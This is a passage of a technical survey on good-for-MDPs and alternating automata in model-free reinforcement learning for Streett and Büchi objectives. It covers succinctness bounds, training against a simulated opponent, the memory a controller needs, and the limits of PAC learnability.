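Nondeterministic GFM automata can also be exponentially smaller than stricter types. Schewe and Tang (2023), in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, study the language of words over 0, 1 and $ in which, for a given m, a 1 is infinitely often followed by m−1 bits and then a $. A GFM automaton with m+2 states can guess at some 1 that the $ will appear in the right position. Wrong guesses are harmless because, in an end-component where the pattern can occur, the automaton gets infinitely many further attempts.

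A deterministic Büchi automaton has to store the recent bits instead. Schewe and Tang proved that it needs at least 2^m/(m+2) states, and Schewe and colleagues later improved this bound to 2^(m−1). For m = 10, the alternating automaton has 12 states, while a deterministic one needs at least 512. Good-for-games Büchi automata are at most quadratically smaller than deterministic ones, so they still need on the order of 2^(m/2) states.

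GFM automata can in turn be exponentially larger than ordinary nondeterministic ones. A second language contains the words in which the letter m places before the first $ is a 1. An ordinary automaton with m+2 states recognises this language, but a GFM automaton needs at least 2^m. The proof uses Markov chains that emit m fixed bits and then random bits until a $ appears, with probability ½ at each step. For m = 2, the chance of acceptance is 1/8 after 00, 3/8 after 01, 5/8 after 10 and 7/8 after 11. The automaton's state after the fixed bits determines its chance of accepting, so each bit pattern needs its own state.

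The same counting argument applies to alternating GFM automata. Nothing random happens during the fixed bits, so the value of the game equals the value of some automaton state that the players can reach when those bits end. There are 2^m different values, so the automaton must have at least 2^m states. An alternating GFM automaton can therefore be exponentially larger than an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton, as well as exponentially smaller.

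*On the Succinctness of Alternating Parity Good-for-Games Automata* (Boker, Kuperberg and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar benefit from alternation under the stricter good-for-games property. Its automata use a parity condition, in which transitions carry numbers and the largest number seen infinitely often must be even. The proof starts from a language L that has a small nondeterministic good-for-games automaton but no small deterministic one. It then builds a new language, whose words are either a followed by a word in L or b followed by a word outside L. A small alternating automaton recognizes this language by using nondeterministic choices after a and universal choices after b. A good-for-games automaton with only one type of choice needs exponentially many states.

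### Testing whether an automaton is good-for-MDPs

The exponential-time test by Schewe and colleagues covers only nondeterministic Büchi automata. They prove that such an automaton is GFM if PSyn is 1 on every Markov chain that meets the objective with probability 1. The exact probabilities in these chains do not matter, so the test can search for a counterexample among trees of possible futures.

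The problem is also PSPACE-hard for alternating automata, because a nondeterministic automaton is an alternating one without universal states. The algorithm does not carry over as easily, because its correctness proof requires that PSyn never exceed PSem, which can fail for alternating automata. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022), by Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz, likewise defines the GFM property only for nondeterministic automata.

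Boker and colleagues give an exponential-time test for whether an alternating parity automaton is good-for-games. *On Succinctness and Recognisability of Alternating Good-for-Games Automata* (2020) shows that polynomial time would suffice for a fixed number of priorities if a conjecture about nondeterministic automata holds. None of these works gives a test for alternating GFM automata, so a designer who changes the construction by Hahn and colleagues needs a new proof that the result is still GFM.

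## Rewards, training and the memory the controller still needs

To train on the alternating automaton, the learning algorithm plays both sides of the game. The acceptance player moves the robot, and the rejection player, which exists only in the training software, issues the challenges. The robot's surroundings remain an ordinary MDP.

Hahn and colleagues rely on earlier work for the reward in this game instead of defining a new one. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) showed how to train two opposing players when a parity condition decides who wins. A Büchi condition is the simplest case of a parity condition, with the number 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on all others.

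### Training against a simulated opponent

The method adds a winning and a losing final state to the game. Each accepting transition ends the episode in the winning state with a small probability ε, and every other transition ends it in the losing state with probability ε². The winning state gives a reward of 1 and the losing state gives 0. The rule depends only on the current transition, so the software can apply it without knowing the MDP's probabilities.

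The coin-toss reward for MDPs has only a winning exit. With a losing exit added, every episode ends with probability 1, however the two players behave. Minimax Q-learning, a standard algorithm for two-player games, is known to converge under this condition. It estimates the value of every move and assumes that the acceptance player picks the move with the highest value and the rejection player picks the one with the lowest.

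The hub example shows why the losing exit uses ε² instead of ε. Suppose the robot always goes to the room named in the current challenge. The rejection player's best reply is to switch challenges each time the robot leaves the hub, which gives one accepting and two non-accepting transitions per round trip. With ε = 0.01, each round trip has a 1% chance of ending in a win and about a 0.02% chance of ending in a loss, so the robot wins about 98% of episodes. A robot that declares at once and always chooses room A passes only two accepting transitions before the rejection player settles in copy 2, so it wins about 2% of episodes. With ε = 0.1, the first robot wins 87% of episodes and the second wins 19%.

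Hahn and colleagues prove that the value of the modified game converges to that of the original game as ε goes to 0, and that for every sufficiently small ε, a strategy that is optimal in the modified game is also optimal in the original. The proof fixes a positional strategy for each player, which leaves a Markov chain. If the chain settles in a component with an accepting transition, the winning exit is much more likely than the losing one, because ε is much larger than ε². As with the coin-toss reward, exits before the chain settles add only a small error, and the safe range for ε depends on the unknown MDP.

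### What the experiments cover

The ATVA paper contains no experiments. The evidence that such games are learnable comes from the 2020 work, in which Hahn and colleagues trained on 14 games with 6 to 99,241 states. The games include tic-tac-toe, a chase between a cop and a robber, and two robots in a grid world. Twelve of the games have Büchi conditions. After training, they fixed the first player's strategy and used their tool Mungojerrie to compute how well it does against the best possible opponent.

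In 13 games, the strategy came within one percentage point of the optimum after less than 15 seconds of training. The exception was the game with two robots, which has 45,784 states. Training on it took about 17 minutes and produced a strategy that wins with probability 0.94, although the optimum and the algorithm's estimate were both 1. These results are averages over three runs, and the researchers tuned the learning parameters separately for each game.

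They also compared the two rewards on five MDPs, treating each as a one-player game. The reward with two exits was faster on two of them and slower on three. In one case it cut the training time from 1,524 seconds to 13. In another, training took 0.36 seconds with the coin-toss reward but more than 2,000 with two exits. Some of these objectives use more than two priorities. The two-exit method then needs higher powers of ε than it does for a Büchi game, which makes it slower.

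None of these games came from an alternating automaton. The experiments show that Büchi games of moderate size are learnable, but they don't compare the alternating construction with a nondeterministic automaton for the same objective. Training might not be faster with the smaller alternating automaton, since the algorithm also has to learn how the opponent should play.

### Why the trained strategy is not yet a controller

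The trained strategy σ assigns an action to each combination of MDP state, Streett state and copy. After training, nobody issues challenges, so nothing determines the copy. The designer can't just keep one copy throughout, because σ's choice of room at the hub depends on the copy. A robot whose copy never changes picks the same room every time and fails.

The controller therefore has to use the robot's history to choose a copy. The proof of Lemma 2, which states that the game's value is at most the true optimum, contains a rule for making this choice.

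The rule compares copies of the same MDP state and Streett state. The original copy has the highest value, because the acceptance player can still declare whenever he likes. Hahn and colleagues call another copy good if σ wins from it with the same probability as from the original copy. From a good copy, every move by the rejection player leads to another good copy. Otherwise she could push the acceptance player's chances below the optimum, and the current copy would not be good. A controller that always follows σ in some good copy therefore loses no probability of success.

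The controller still has to decide which good copy to follow. It considers only copies that can occur when the acceptance player uses σ, and picks the numbered copy whose green set the robot visited longest ago. Ties go to the higher number. If no numbered copy qualifies, it uses copy 0, or the original copy if copy 0 does not qualify either.

To apply this rule, the controller keeps a latest appearance record (LAR), which lists the pairs by how recently the robot visited their green sets. Each visit to a green state moves its pair to the front. At the hub, the list can be in either of two orders. After a visit to room A, pair 2 is the oldest, so the controller follows σ in copy 2 and sends the robot to room B. Pair 1 is then the oldest, so the robot goes back to room A. The robot keeps alternating between the rooms and succeeds with certainty.

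It remains to show that, while success is still possible, the controller cannot get stuck in a component where the Streett condition fails. Suppose it settles in such a component and follows the original copy there. Then σ never declares, so the chance of winning the game from that component is 0.

Otherwise, σ has declared, and some pair has a red state in the component but no green state. The rejection player could challenge the pair at that red state, so the pair's copy is also good. The robot keeps visiting the green sets that the component contains, and their pairs keep returning to the front of the list, while pairs whose green sets are absent move to the back. The controller eventually follows the copy of one of these absent-green pairs and never leaves it, and that copy remains good and the oldest. Hahn and colleagues use this to rule out a failing component in which the controller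 keeps changing copies or stays in copy 0.

In the only remaining case, the controller follows a single numbered copy forever. The robot then behaves exactly as σ would against an opponent who issues that challenge and never drops it. That opponent is certain to win, so the numbered copy has value 0. Because this copy is good, the original copy also has value 0. The controller can therefore fail only where there was no chance of winning the game, and its overall success probability equals the value of the game.

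### How large the record can get

The LAR is used only after training, and Hahn and colleagues write that the blow-up it causes is "not necessary while learning the optimal strategy". Their claim is correct for the acceptance player's part of the game, which has at most k+2 times as many states as the product with the Streett automaton. The algorithm must also store values for the rejection player, who has up to k+1 replies to each action.

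At that point, however, the list can have up to k! orders, and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that all of them could be reachable. For k = 10, that is 3,628,800 orders, compared with 2^k = 1,024. In the example with ten offices, a nondeterministic GFM automaton needs at most 5,122 states, and a positional strategy on its product needs no further memory. A table with one entry for every order could therefore be far larger than the controller built from that automaton, which the construction was meant to avoid.

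Hahn and co-authors also point out that the controller often needs less memory. Mistakes in the order do no harm if they happen only finitely often. The controller therefore has to keep the list only in parts of the product where the run might stay forever, and only for the pairs that occur there. If a building has ten pairs but the robot can settle only in wings with three pairs each, six orders per wing are enough. In the preprint's own example, the last letter read already determines the order, so the list adds no states.

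The number of orders also overstates the storage needed. Software can store the list itself, which takes 22 bits for ten pairs, and look up the action in the trained table. Finding the good copies may be harder in practice, because the definition requires two values to be exactly equal and training produces only estimates. A positive ε can also make equally good copies look slightly different. A designer would have to choose a tolerance, and the proof doesn't show how large it should be.

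### Replacing the record with a coin or a counter

An MDP doesn't need a memory of size k! for this. In *Trading memory for randomness*, Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004) showed that MDPs have optimal randomised memoryless strategies for all Muller objectives, in which success depends only on which states recur infinitely often. Streett conditions are Muller objectives. A memoryless strategy here uses no memory beyond the current state of the product with the Streett automaton. Tossing a coin at the hub is one such strategy.

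The result doesn't extend to environments with a real opponent. Horn's *Dicing on the Streett* describes two-player games with k Streett pairs and on the order of k² states in which even a randomised winning strategy needs k! memory states.

Horn notes that a memory of size k is enough for an MDP controller that may not use randomness. Inside an accepting end-component, the controller can use a counter to track which of the green sets present there to visit next. It heads for that set until the robot reaches it, then advances the counter to the next set. The robot visits all these sets infinitely often with probability 1, and a pair with no green state in the component has no red state there either, so every pair holds. For k = 10, the counter needs at most ten values. But the designer has to know where the accepting end-components are and which actions lead to each green set. A model-free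 learner starts without this information.

The theorem on randomised strategies doesn't provide a training method either, because no discounted or average reward on the Streett product can make the coin toss at the hub the only optimal strategy.

The trained game strategy makes it possible to avoid this, though Hahn and colleagues do not discuss the option. The designer can keep the simulated opponent running after training and have it choose at random among its permitted moves. The controller then follows σ and needs to remember only the current copy, so k+2 memory values are enough.

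The argument uses the probability of winning that σ guarantees against the worst opponent. If the robot settled in a component that violates pair i, the random opponent would eventually issue challenge i there. An opponent who kept that challenge would win, so the guarantee is 0 throughout the component. Random moves cannot reduce the guarantee on average, because it is already calculated for the worst move at every step. The probability of settling in a component that satisfies the Streett condition is therefore at least the guarantee at the start.

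This controller needs neither the LAR nor a test for good copies. However, random challenges can leave a room unvisited for many trips in a row, whereas the LAR sends the robot to each room on every second trip.

### Other ways to learn these objectives

A smaller automaton can't remove a more basic limit on learning. A learning algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee if it returns a nearly optimal strategy with high probability after a finite number of interactions that can be fixed in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022) proves that this is possible for an LTL formula exactly if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. No fixed number of steps can settle whether a controller visits two rooms infinitely often, so no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee for that goal.

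Suppose the robot can use two corridors, one of which traps it forever with probability one in a million per trip. If it always uses that corridor, it eventually fails with probability 1, but if it always uses the other, it succeeds. After a thousand trips through each, a learner will almost certainly have seen no difference. More trips would reveal this trap, but no fixed number is enough in general because the probability could always be smaller. The theorem is about the objective, so it applies whichever type of automaton represents the objective. The guarantee for Büchi games is compatible with the theorem because it holds only for ε below an unknown threshold.

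*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which translates objectives into average rewards, also proves that an algorithm can learn optimal strategies in the limit by solving a sequence of discounted problems. The user doesn't have to guess a safe ε or ζ. However, the method starts from a deterministic Rabin automaton, and Boker's lower bound implies that translating a Streett automaton into one can increase the total size exponentially.

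In the March 2026 journal article *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues use nondeterministic GFM Büchi automata. Their agent learns during a single uninterrupted run, without the resets that the two-exit reward needs. Their basic setting requires every state of the MDP to be reachable from every other. It also requires that a run satisfying the objective still satisfies it if any finite sequence of events is added at the beginning. The hub example meets both conditions and needs only a three-state Büchi automaton.

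Researchers have also adapted minimisation techniques for good-for-games automata to shrink nondeterministic GFM automata, which makes the product smaller without adding an opponent. The alternating automaton is unsuitable when the environment itself contains an opponent, because it is not good-for-games. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) uses deterministic Rabin automata for that setting.
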